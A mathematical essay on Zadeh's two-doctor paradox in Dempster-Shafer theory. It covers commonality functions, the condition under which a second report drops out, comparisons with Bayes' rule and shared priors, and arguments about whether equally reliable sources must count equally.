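The story about coded messages, in which normalisation rules out every pair of messages that cannot both be true, shows this without algebra. Suppose each doctor draws one set at random, in proportion to the masses, and this is repeated 1,000 times. The second doctor draws C about 800 times, and those rounds are discarded whatever the first doctor drew. In the remaining 200 or so, the second doctor's draw is compatible with everything the first doctor could have drawn. Whether a round survives therefore depends only on the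 second doctor's draw. Because the two draws are independent, the surviving rounds are a fair sample of the first doctor's opinion, and the first doctor's draws in them split about 120 to 80.

### Striking out meningitis

Another route to the same answer goes through conditioning, which means learning for certain that the answer lies in some set. In this theory, conditioning is a special case of combination: one combines the report with another that puts all its mass on the set in question. Write m_AB for the report with everything on {A, B}, and ⊕ for combination by Dempster's rule. Both of the first doctor's focal sets already lie inside {A, B}, so conditioning on {A, B} leaves the first report as it was. Because the grouping of reports does not matter,

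$$m_1\oplus m_2=(m_1\oplus m_{AB})\oplus m_2=m_1\oplus(m_{AB}\oplus m_2).$$

The bracket on the right is the second doctor's report once meningitis (C) is ruled out. Tchamova and Dezert do this in steps. Since C is impossible, the mass b2 on Θ moves to {A, B}, where it joins b1. One then drops the mass on C and divides the remaining b1 + b2 by itself, which gives a mass of 1 on {A, B}. For a patient who has either a tumour or a concussion, that report is vacuous, so combining it with the first report leaves the first report unchanged.

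Tchamova and Dezert agree that this "perfectly explains" the output, but they present it as a devil's advocate's argument and reject it as fallacious. They object that the reasoning is asymmetric because it takes the first doctor's exclusion of meningitis as settled and adjusts the second doctor's report to fit, although the first doctor has only partial knowledge.

The procedure treats both doctors the same, so the asymmetry comes from their reports. One may condition each report on whatever the other leaves possible. The second doctor rules nothing out, so the first report stays the same. If the second doctor had excluded a concussion, with 0.2 on "tumour or meningitis" and 0.8 on meningitis, the first doctor's {A, B} would have shrunk to A, and combining the reports would have made a tumour certain. In that case, each doctor's exclusion holds whatever the other's opinion. Zadeh's example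 also produces certainty, because confining a report to a single answer makes that answer certain.

The remaining objection is about what a doctor's zero means, and whether it should count as settled. We cannot settle that with algebra, but the algebra does show what rejecting the result would require. Klawonn and Smets prove that Dempster's rule without normalisation is the only combination rule that meets two requirements: new evidence moves mass only from a set to its subsets, and conditioning on a fact before taking in a report gives the same answer as conditioning afterwards. They add that their conclusions still apply with normalisation. Anyone who wants the second doctor's meningitis to count must therefore violate one of these requirements, for instance by giving some of the conflict back to C.

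### A function that multiplies

Both explanations rely on the particular numbers and sets in the example. To find out exactly when a second report drops out, it helps to describe a report by a different function. The *commonality* of a set S, written Q(S), is the total mass on sets that contain all of S:

$$Q(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S} m(T)$$

For a single answer this is the same as plausibility. For larger sets it is smaller, because it counts only the focal sets that contain every member of S, while plausibility counts every focal set that overlaps S.

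Klawonn and Smets seem to give commonality a practical interpretation in their flow tables, although they remark that it has none. They show that the diagonal entries of a report's table are its commonalities, so Q(S) is the share of existing mass on S that stays on S when the report arrives. In the table above, the 0.2 in both rows is the second doctor's commonality for A and for {A, B}.

The point of the function is that Dempster's rule becomes multiplication. An intersection X ∩ Y contains S exactly when X contains S and Y contains S. The products that land on sets containing S therefore add up to Q1(S) × Q2(S). Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, and Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, both give this formula for the rule without normalisation. With normalisation it becomes, for every non-empty S,

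$$Q_{12}(S)=\frac{Q_1(S)\,Q_2(S)}{1-K}.$$

The shortcut for single answers mentioned earlier, in which plausibilities multiply, is one case of this. For the two doctors, with 1 − K = 0.2, the figures are:

| Set | First doctor's Q | Second doctor's Q | Product | Product ÷ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
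| {A, C} | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the first doctor's. It contains all the information in the masses, because one can always recover them from the commonalities by adding and subtracting. For example, the mass on {A, B} is Q({A, B}) − Q(Θ) = 0.4, and the mass on A is Q(A) − Q({A, B}) − Q({A, C}) + Q(Θ) = 0.6.

The second doctor's column ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but it is constant in the three rows that matter, where the first doctor's entry is not zero.

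### When does a report drop out?

That observation generalises. The derivation that follows is original here, though it needs nothing beyond the product formula.

The combined report equals the first report exactly when Q1(S) × Q2(S) / (1 − K) = Q1(S) for every non-empty S. If Q1(S) is zero, the equation holds automatically. If Q1(S) is positive, dividing by it gives Q2(S) = 1 − K. Q1(S) is positive exactly when S is a subset of one of the first report's focal sets, so Q2 must have the same positive value on every non-empty subset of every one of those focal sets.

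The converse is also true. If Q2 has one positive value c on all those subsets, then every combined commonality is c/(1 − K) times the first report's, and so is every combined mass. The first report's masses and the combined masses each sum to 1, so this factor is 1 and c = 1 − K.

In terms of focal sets, the condition has two parts:

1. Each focal set of the second report contains the whole of F or none of it, for every focal set F of the first report.
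2. The total mass on the second report's sets that contain F is the same for every such F, and is above zero.

The condition is simpler if the first report's focal sets overlap. Suppose two of them, F and G, share an answer x. If a focal set of the second report touches F, it must contain all of F, including x, so it also touches G and must contain all of G. When a chain of such overlaps connects all the first report's focal sets, every focal set of the second report must either contain the entire core of the first or miss it completely. At least one must contain it, since otherwise the two reports conflict totally. The second part of the condition then holds automatically. In the two-doctor example, A lies inside {A, B}, so the focal sets overlap, the core is {A, B}, and the second doctor's three sets all satisfy the condition.

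Without the overlap, the second report can take more forms and still change nothing. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, with nothing on the pair, and the second puts 0.1 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.8 on C. Although the second doctor names A and B separately, the combination is still 0.6 and 0.4 because that doctor supports them equally. If the second doctor instead puts 0.15 on A and 0.05 on B, the result is 0.818 on A and 0.182 on B.

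In this non-overlapping case, the second report can change nothing even when neither source excludes an answer. A doctor who assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three diseases gets the same numbers back after combining them with those of a colleague who assigns a third to each. The colleague's report is not vacuous, and K is two thirds. Few people would find the result strange, though, since the colleague favors no disease. The original example has the same structure within {A, B}, but it looks much worse because of the 0.8 assigned outside that set.

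The pattern is also fragile. If the first doctor leaves any mass on Θ, then Θ is a focal set, and only a vacuous second report, with all its mass on Θ, meets the condition. This is why the second opinion made a difference in the ordinary case, where the first doctor kept 0.4 on Θ.

Denœux examines the same fact by removing a source from a combined report. If one of two combined reports turns out to be unfounded, it can be removed by dividing commonalities, provided it left some mass on the whole frame. Otherwise, some of the divisions are by zero. Removing the second doctor's report from the combined report therefore recovers the first doctor's, but with only the combined report and the first doctor's, one cannot recover the second doctor's, since four of the seven divisions are 0/0, or even tell that there was a second report.

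Denœux also thinks that most states of belief, and perhaps all, should leave some mass on the whole frame. In a coin toss, for example, putting 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails assumes a perfectly balanced coin, which no real coin is, so he suggests keeping a small mass ε on "heads or tails". By that standard, no real examination could support a report as strong as the first doctor's.

Tchamova and Dezert go too far when they write that the first source imposes its opinion on any other source whose core includes the first one's core. If "core" has its usual meaning, the union of the focal sets, this is wrong, because a second doctor can leave all three diseases possible and still shift the result, as the variants below show. If it has the meaning they give it, the collection of focal sets, the claim does not cover their own example, because A is a focal set for the first doctor but not for the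 second. The exclusion of meningitis does carry over to every combination, whatever the cores, but the return of the complete first report needs the stricter condition.

### A doctor who can tell the two apart

We can test the condition by breaking it slightly, moving 0.05 of the second doctor's 0.1 on {A, B} to B alone. This gives the second doctor a little evidence for a concussion specifically. The products for A now sum to 0.09 and those for {A, B} to 0.06, while the first doctor's {A, B} combined with the second doctor's B gives 0.02 for B. Dividing by the total of 0.17 gives 0.529 on A, 0.118 on B and 0.353 on {A, B}.

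Other small changes have similar effects:

| Second doctor's report | Q2 for A, B and {A, B} | K | A | B | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 moves from {A, B} to B | 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.529 | 0.118 | 0.353 |
| 0.05 moves from {A, B} to A | 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 moves from C to {B, C} | 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.364 |

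In the last row, the second doctor assigns 0.05 to "concussion or meningitis", which means "not a tumour". This lowers the belief in a tumour by more than 0.05, but the 0.75 the doctor assigns to meningitis still has no effect on the belief in meningitis.

So the rule does respond quite strongly to the second doctor on the one question the first doctor left open. In the original example, the second doctor's evidence doesn't help answer that question, because it gives a tumour and a concussion the same low plausibility of 0.2.

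If the second doctor does distinguish between A and B, the mass on C affects the result indirectly. Suppose this doctor still puts 0.05 on B and 0.05 on {A, B}, but leaves the remaining 0.9 on Θ, with nothing on meningitis. The result is then 0.588 on A, 0.021 on B and 0.392 on {A, B}, a much smaller shift than with 0.8 on C. In that case, striking out meningitis removes four fifths of the second doctor's report, so the 0.05 on B grows to a quarter of what is left. A doctor who is mostly convinced of meningitis therefore has more influence on the choice between a tumour and a concussion than a doctor who is mostly undecided. This is arguably odder than the original example, and it follows from the same arithmetic.

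### Any number of doctors

The hundred colleagues who all suspected meningitis could not change the result either. Each doctor who gives the same report as the second has a commonality of 0.2 on A, B and {A, B}, so n of them together have 0.2ⁿ on each, and this common factor cancels in normalization. The doctors need not agree on the numbers. One may put 0.98 on meningitis and another 0.1, as long as each assigns mass only to sets that contain both A and B or neither.

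What makes the case uncomfortable is how convincing the new doctors are when one combines their reports without the first doctor's:

| Doctors like the second | Their joint mass on meningitis | K over all reports, first doctor included | Final A and {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.96 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999999 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

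Ten independent doctors together are practically certain of meningitis, but adding the first doctor's report makes meningitis impossible and gives a tumour 0.6.

If one more colleague joins the ten and assigns 0.05 to B, as in the previous test, the result is again 0.529, 0.118 and 0.353, the same as if the ten had never examined the patient. This holds for any number of doctors who agree on meningitis, even though the one who disagrees has only a faint reason to prefer a concussion.

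Only the conflict accumulates. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* already had a measure for it, the weight of conflict, which *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) defines as the logarithm of the normalisation constant, 1/(1 − K). For one doctor like the second, the weight is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. Each further doctor adds the same amount, so ten bring it to 16.1. The weight of conflict therefore reflects the growing case against the first doctor, while the combined masses stay the same.

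Extreme conflict also causes a practical problem in computation. With ten such doctors, 1 − K is about one ten-millionth, and software has to divide by it. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) notes that training a network with Dempster's rule requires an artificial floor under 1 − K. The floor has no meaning in the theory, and it suppresses the high-conflict cases the theory is supposed to handle. In the two-doctor example, a floor would also prevent the exact cancellation, but the output would change because of the programmer's choice of floor, not because of any evidence about the patient.

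### What is left of the second doctor

With the standard numbers, the second doctor's report affects the calculation only through K = 0.8, which normalisation removes from the output. Pichon and Denœux describe Dempster's rule as an unnormalised rule followed by normalisation, so we can look at the result before normalisation. It has 0.12 on A, 0.08 on {A, B} and 0.8 on the empty set. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* interprets mass on the empty set as the amount of contradiction between the sources, and notes that the normalised rule "simply gets rid of contradiction".

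Stopping before normalization makes the disagreement visible, so the output no longer equals the first doctor's report, but the second doctor still has no influence over the diagnosis. The masses on A and {A, B} are still in the ratio three to two, and meningitis still has no mass. The 0.8 also doesn't identify the disease the second doctor put it on. If the frame had a fourth disease that the first doctor also excluded, and the second doctor had put the 0.8 on that instead, the output would be identical. K also doesn't show how the second doctor divided the other 0.2 between {A, B} and Θ.

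Aragão and Alcântara attribute the anomaly to the "very structure" of the combination rule. They are right about two features of the result. Because the rule takes intersections, a single exclusion stands against any amount of contrary evidence, and because it normalises, the result doesn't show how much contrary evidence there was. But the balance between a tumour and a concussion is unchanged because the second doctor's report contains no evidence on that point.

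A repair can also fix one of the two structural features and leave the other. The replacement rule that Aragão and Alcântara propose meets their definition of success, because its output differs from the first doctor's report, but it still gives meningitis zero.

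## Would Bayes' rule also ignore the second doctor?

Bayes' rule also returns the first doctor's answer unchanged if each report describes what one examination showed. It gives a different answer if the reports are final opinions and both doctors started with the same unequal probabilities for the diseases. The masses do not always show which kind of report a doctor meant, and much of the published dispute over Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule depends on this distinction.

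### The example in probabilities

Bayes' rule starts from a *prior*, a probability for each answer before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by a *likelihood*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the answer were true, then rescales the products to sum to 1 to get the *posterior*. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, because the rescaling removes any common factor.

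Bayes' rule needs likelihoods, which a mass function doesn't contain, so we first have to translate the example. The plausibilities of the single answers are a natural choice, because Dempster's rule multiplies them just as Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent findings. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, rescales these plausibilities to sum to 1 and treats them as probabilities. Combining two reports and then rescaling gives the same probabilities as rescaling each report first and then multiplying. Enders, Brodzik and Pellegrini, in *Algebra of Dempster-Shafer evidence accumulation*, prove the same result by using Dempster's rule to combine a report with one that puts equal mass on every single answer, which gives the rescaled plausibilities. The translation is therefore equivalent to adding a uniform prior as another source.

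For the two doctors, with the standard numbers, it gives:

| | A (tumour) | B (concussion) | C (meningitis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor's likelihoods | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second doctor's likelihoods | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Posterior from the first doctor alone | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Posterior from the second doctor alone | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.692 |
| Posterior from both | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |

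Suppose there are 3,000 patients, 1,000 with each disease. The first doctor's finding occurs in all the tumour patients, 400 of the concussion patients and none of the meningitis patients. Of the 1,400 patients who have it, 71.4 per cent have a tumour. The second doctor's finding occurs in 200 tumour patients, 200 concussion patients and 900 meningitis patients. If the two findings are independent within each disease, 200 tumour patients and 80 concussion patients have both, so 71.4 per cent of the patients with both findings have a tumour. The second finding leaves this percentage unchanged because it cuts the tumour and concussion groups to a fifth, and the 900 meningitis patients who have it do not have the first.

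The result does not depend on a uniform prior. If tumours were three times as common as concussions, the first doctor's finding would raise the odds of a tumour over a concussion to 7.5 to 1, and the second doctor's would leave them there. A Bayesian who accepts these likelihoods must also accept that a hundred colleagues who suspect meningitis would not change these odds.

The translation does lose information. As Denœux points out, we cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether evidence is lacking or conflicting. Suppose the second doctor had put 0.1 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.8 on C. Bayes' rule would still give 0.714 and 0.286. Dempster's rule would now give those figures too, instead of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, so the second report would have removed the first doctor's remaining indecision.

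### A zero that no evidence can undo

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of meningitis stays at zero because zero times any likelihood is zero. Tchamova and Dezert's complaint that the first doctor's exclusion works like an absolute truth therefore applies to Bayes' rule too.

Bayesians usually blame the person who assigned the probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving probability 0 or 1 to anything except statements that are true or false by logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese. If we gave it probability 0, samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts could not change our minds.

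Suppose the first doctor had followed this advice and given meningitis a likelihood of one in a million. After one second opinion, the posterior for meningitis would be about three in a million, which is effectively zero. But each opinion like the second doctor's multiplies the odds of meningitis against a tumour by 4.5, so after ten of them the posterior would be 0.71. If the first doctor had given meningitis a likelihood of exactly zero, the posterior would still be zero.

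Cromwell's rule does not affect the other half of the result, the odds of a tumour against a concussion. These odds stay at 2.5 to 1 whatever the first doctor's likelihood for meningitis, because the second doctor's finding is as likely with a tumour as with a concussion.

### Opinions that share a prior

A doctor who is asked for an opinion does not always report only what the examination showed. The answer may already include background knowledge, such as how common each disease is, and in that case it is a posterior. If two doctors rely on the same background knowledge, both of their opinions contain it, and multiplying the opinions counts it twice. Dezert and Tchamova give the correct formula in their erratum, for findings Z1 and Z2 that are independent once the true answer X is fixed:

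$$P(X\mid Z_1,Z_2)\;\propto\;\frac{P(X\mid Z_1)\,P(X\mid Z_2)}{P(X)}$$

Dividing by the prior P(X) takes out the extra copy.

Suppose both doctors know that tumours are three times as common as concussions in patients like this one. Their prior is 0.6 for a tumour and 0.2 for each of the other diseases, and their final opinions are the two single-doctor posteriors in the table above. The second doctor started from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a tumour and now considers a tumour and a concussion equally probable. The examination must have shifted the odds towards a concussion by a factor of three, so the second doctor's even odds are evidence for a concussion over a tumour.

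The formula gives 0.714 × 0.154 / 0.6 = 0.183 for a tumour and 0.286 × 0.154 / 0.2 = 0.220 for a concussion. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.455 and 0.545. The second opinion has made a concussion the more likely diagnosis, although the second doctor never favoured it over a tumour. The calculation is shorter using the odds of a tumour against a concussion: 2.5 × 1 / 3 = 0.83.

Under this reading, the second opinion leaves the result unchanged only when its odds between a tumour and a concussion equal the prior odds, meaning that the examination did not shift the doctor towards either diagnosis.

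The masses in the original example fit the first reading better. The second doctor leaves 0.2 undivided. A doctor who knew that tumours were three times as common, and weighed that against the examination to reach even odds, could instead have put equal mass on A and on B. Anyone collecting opinions from real doctors would still have to ask which reading applies, because doctors do not usually separate their findings from what they already expected.

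### The dispute over priors

Dezert and Tchamova, working with Deqiang Han and J.-M. Tacnet, built a general argument from the shared prior in two 2013 conference papers, *Why Dempster's fusion rule is not a generalization of Bayes fusion rule* and *Why Dempster's rule doesn't behave as Bayes rule with informative priors*. They conclude that Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule only if every report puts all its mass on single answers and the prior is either uniform or vacuous. With any other prior, they argue, the two rules are incompatible, so Dempster's rule cannot be a generalisation of Bayes' rule.

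Their example has two possible answers, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Three sources, each with its own finding, hold posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.6 and 0.4. With the corrected formula from the erratum, Bayes' rule makes the first answer the likelier one. Dempster's rule applied directly to the posteriors makes it unlikely, and adding the prior as a fourth source makes it more unlikely still:

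| Calculation | First answer, before rescaling | Second answer, before rescaling | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule: multiply the posteriors, divide by the prior twice | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.727 |
| Dempster's rule on the three posteriors | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Dempster's rule on the three posteriors and the prior | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.04 |

The prior odds are 1 to 4 against the first answer. The first source moves them to 1 to 9, a factor of 4/9. The second moves them from 1 to 4 to even, a factor of 4, and the third moves them from 1 to 4 to 3 to 2, a factor of 6. Together the findings multiply the prior odds by 10.7, which gives 8 to 3 in favour of the first answer. Multiplying the posteriors instead counts the prior odds three times, and adding the prior as a source counts them a fourth time, which is too many for the evidence to overcome.

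The second source's even split looks neutral but is fairly strong evidence, like the second doctor's report in the 3-to-1 case. Dempster's rule does treat an even split over single answers as neutral, as it did with the colleague who gave each disease a third. When Bayes' rule merges posteriors, a report changes nothing only if it matches the prior. An even split matches the prior only if the prior is uniform, which is why the 2013 papers make an exception for that case.

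The erratum withdrew part of the 2014 article that followed these papers, but left this argument in place. The original formula for several sources divided by the prior only once, which is correct for two sources but not for three. In the example it gives 0.4 for the first answer, whereas merging the same posteriors two at a time gives 0.727, so the result seemed to depend on how the sources were grouped. The corrected formula gives 0.727 either way. Dezert and Tchamova also retracted a remark about sources whose posteriors all equal the prior. Bayes' rule returns the prior in that case, whether or not it is uniform.

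In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) accept that multiplying posteriors goes wrong, but they blame the choice of inputs. Each posterior already contains the prior, so the user should take it out before combining. Dividing each of the three posteriors by the prior and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives normalised likelihoods of 0.308 and 0.692, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.857 and 0.143. Dempster's rule then combines these with the prior, entered once, and gives 0.727. Xu and colleagues prove that, with these inputs, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule for any prior and any number of independent findings.

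They also give a simpler example, a Covid-19 test. One person in ten is infected, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of the others. Bayes' rule gives someone who tests positive a one-third chance of being infected. Dempster's rule gives the same figure when it combines the prior (0.1 and 0.9) with the normalised likelihoods (0.818 and 0.182). If the user combined the prior with the posterior of one third instead, the result would be 0.053, and a positive test would appear to have nearly halved the chance of infection.

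Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about what the inputs to Dempster's rule should be. Shafer's requirement that the evidence be distinct supports Xu and colleagues here, because three posteriors built on the same prior do not meet it. The critics' example therefore misuses the rule. The mistake is easy to make, because probabilities from several experts look exactly like mass functions on single answers, and Dempster's formula has no term for a common prior. The Bayesian formula does, so a user who does not know the prior can at least see that a number is missing.

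Other writers describe the relation between the two rules differently. The first requirement for agreement in *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013) is that the prior be an ordinary probability function, as it is in the critics' example. Mahler (2011), in *Dempster's combination is a special case of Bayes' rule*, reverses the usual relation by deriving updating by Dempster's rule from updating by Bayes' rule. Wang's *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1994) argues that the theory cannot hold both that probability functions are belief functions and that Dempster's rule can combine any belief functions based on distinct evidence. The reply by Xu and colleagues gives up part of the second claim in practice, because it allows a probability function only as the prior or as a normalised likelihood.

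Xu and colleagues also defend the two-doctor result, in a version where the first doctor puts some mass on concussion alone as well. They argue that meningitis stays excluded because Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule both assume fully reliable evidence, and that the second doctor has left the choice between the other two diseases to the first. The calculations above support the first point however one reads the reports. The second point depends on reading the second doctor's undivided mass as a lack of evidence, so it fails for a doctor who began at 3 to 1 and ended at even odds.

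### Masses as facts about a population

Masses can also be read as shares of a population, and *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Brodzik and Enders, 2011) uses this reading to find a clash with Dempster's rule. In this report's notation, one source puts 1/4 on A and 3/4 on {B, C}, and the other puts 1/2 on {A, B} and 1/2 on C. Only A and C have no answer in common, so K = 1/8. The paper then treats both reports as partial information about one fixed probability distribution. If A has probability 1/4 and C has 1/2, B must have the remaining 1/4.

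| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| One distribution that satisfies both reports | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Brodzik and Enders vary the masses and find that the two methods agree only when K = 0. In a second version, the first source moves 1/4 of its mass from {B, C} to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives B a probability between 2/7 and 3/7. Treating the two reports as facts about one distribution gives a probability between 0 and 1/4, so the intervals do not overlap. They conclude that the masses Dempster's rule produces do not, in general, have a probabilistic interpretation.

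Their comparison does not use Bayes' rule. With plausibilities as likelihoods, the first source gives (1/4, 3/4, 3/4) and the second gives 1/2 for every answer. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule then gives 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. These are the same figures Dempster's rule gives, as they must be under the theorem that Enders and Brodzik proved with Pellegrini. The two rows of the table answer different questions. The statements that a quarter of patients have A and that half of the same patients have C cannot conflict, because nobody is in both groups. Two independent and uncertain clues about one patient can conflict, since one may point to A and the other to C. The example is a good reason not to use Dempster's rule on population shares, but it does not show that the rule mishandles independent clues.

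Read as population shares, the first doctor's report implies that no patients of this kind have meningitis, and the second's implies that at least 80 per cent do. No distribution fits both, so this method would show that at least one doctor is wrong. It would neither return the first doctor's report nor produce a compromise. Averaging the opinions, as people often do with equally reliable peers, would keep some belief in meningitis, but it is a different procedure from Bayes' rule.

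Dezert, Tchamova and Han raise a related objection to conditioning, the step used earlier to explain why the second report drops out, in *Total Belief Theorem and Generalized Bayes' Theorem*. They use Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the other two thirds are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces that it is not black. Conditioning by Dempster's rule moves the whole two thirds to yellow, so the probability of red is exactly 1/3. But if the urn contains no yellow balls, a ball that is not black must be red, so the true probability of red can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1.

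Dezert and colleagues prefer a conditioning formula by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which does return those limits:

$$\text{Bel}(X\mid Y)=\frac{\text{Bel}(X\cap Y)}{\text{Bel}(X\cap Y)+\text{Pl}(\bar X\cap Y)}$$

Here X̄ means "not X". A matching formula for plausibility swaps Bel and Pl on the right-hand side.

Changing the formula doesn't change the result for either doctor. Once meningitis is ruled out, the second doctor's belief in a tumour is 0 / (0 + 0.2) = 0 and the plausibility is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1, so the second doctor is still completely ignorant about which of the two remaining diseases it is. The first doctor's belief in a tumour is still 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The objection to Dempster's conditioning may be sound for the urn, but it does not apply to this example.

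Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule can merge the two reports differently if each mass function stands for a range of possible probabilities. Assume a uniform prior, and suppose the second doctor has exact probabilities in mind but has not said how the 0.2 on {A, B} and Θ divides. If all of it goes to a tumour, the second doctor's probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and multiplying them by the first doctor's makes a tumour certain. If all of it goes to a concussion, and so does the first doctor's 0.4 on {A, B}, a concussion becomes certain. A Bayesian who allowed for every possible division could put the probability of a tumour anywhere from 0 to 1, while Dempster's rule keeps it between 0.6 and 1.

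Xu and colleagues give their own example of the same effect. One source puts 0.8 on the first of two answers, 0.1 on the second and 0.1 on the pair, undecided between them. The other puts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the same three. Dempster's rule gives the first answer a belief of 0.897 and a plausibility of 0.923. Assigning all the undecided mass to the first answer before combining gives 0.973, which is above that range. They conclude that belief and plausibility are not bounds on a true probability, citing Dempster's 2008 statement that "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". They would leave the undecided mass as it is until other evidence settles it. On that view, the second doctor has no hidden odds between a tumour and a concussion, and the first doctor's 0.6 stands. A Bayesian who thinks there must be such odds would say that the second opinion makes the choice between the two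 diseases completely uncertain.

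## Must equally reliable sources count equally?

Once the first doctor has ruled out meningitis, no number of further opinions can make it a possible diagnosis again under either Dempster's rule or Bayes' rule. Tchamova and Dezert object that this is unfair to the second doctor, because their example stipulates that the two doctors are equally reliable. Whether the result contradicts that stipulation depends on what "equally reliable" means.

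### Equal trust and equal influence

Tchamova and Dezert explain "equally reliable" as "equally truthful", meaning that nobody has more reason to doubt one doctor than the other. They conclude that both opinions have to enter the result on equal terms, but this does not follow, because two equally trusted opinions can still influence the result unequally.

Suppose two equally careful witnesses watch a car drive away. One reports a red hatchback. The other, who had a worse view, reports only that the car was red. Merging the accounts gives "a red hatchback", which is what the first witness said, although the second witness was informative and just as trustworthy. Tchamova and Dezert's own example includes a case like this, where b1 = b2 = 0.5 and nothing is assigned to meningitis. Requiring every informative source to change the outcome is therefore too strong. The critics need a narrower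 principle, that evidence *against* a report must be able to change it.

Dempster's rule does treat the doctors equally. If they swapped reports, the result would still be 0.6 and 0.4, and the doctor who had "dictated" the outcome would now be the one whose opinion disappeared. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call a rule for revising opinions in light of other people's dictatorial if its outcome always equals the opinion of one of the people involved. Dempster's rule doesn't favor either doctor in this way. One doctor's report determines the result here because it excludes an answer, and either doctor can make such a report.

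### Absolute and relative truth

The critics also have an argument that does not rely on fairness. Dezert and colleagues distinguish absolute truth, which rests on everything anyone will eventually know, from relative truth, which rests on what one source knows at the moment. The first doctor has seen only part of the evidence, so Tchamova and Dezert call "not meningitis" a conditional truth, one that holds given that doctor's findings. In their view, ruling out meningitis for every doctor mistakes it for an absolute truth.

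This matches how people talk. A doctor who says "it isn't meningitis" after a scan expects to reconsider if a spinal fluid test comes back positive.

But making the exclusion relative to the first doctor's evidence does not make it revisable. If the first doctor's findings rule out meningitis, no patient with those findings has it, including those who also have the second doctor's findings. In probability notation, if P(C | E1) = 0, then P(C | E1, E2) = 0 for any further evidence E2 that has a positive chance of occurring alongside E1. Later evidence can therefore change a probability of 0.3 that partial evidence justified, but not a zero.

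If the spinal fluid test does overturn the diagnosis, then the doctor was wrong to think the scan had ruled out meningitis. So the critics want to allow for error rather than incomplete knowledge, which belief functions can already express. A doctor whose scan bears only on tumours can put 0.6 on a tumour and leave 0.4 on Θ, as the first doctor did in the ordinary case. Moving that 0.4 to {A, B} adds the claim that the evidence excludes meningitis however one reads it.

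### Shafer's witness and coded message

Shafer argues in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that people construct probabilities rather than find them ready-made. To construct belief functions, they compare their evidence with standard cases in which the chances are known.

Shafer's simplest standard case is a witness of uncertain reliability. Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90 per cent of the time in his experience, so he puts 0.9 on "a tree fell on my car". He leaves the other 0.1 on the whole frame, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. He uses the earlier witnesses' record to decide how far to trust Betty, even though none of them mentioned trees or cars, and takes the content from what she says. If he already knew that no tree had fallen, he would conclude that Betty was unreliable this time,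 and her report would become vacuous.

The coded message, which Pichon used to derive Dempster's rule, extends this to reports with several focal sets. In Shafer's version, Betty knows the true answer and picks a set of answers that contains it, and Sally encodes her message. The only uncertainty is therefore in the decoding.

The sender in Shafer's standard case possesses absolute truth, which is what Tchamova and Dezert object to. In this story, the first doctor's message has a 0.6 chance of meaning "tumour" and a 0.4 chance of meaning "tumour or concussion". Neither meaning allows meningitis, and the message is true, so the patient does not have meningitis. The second doctor's message is also true, so it cannot have meant "meningitis", although that was its most likely meaning beforehand. On this account both doctors are equally truthful, as the example requires, and the receiver has only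 learned something about how to decode the second message.

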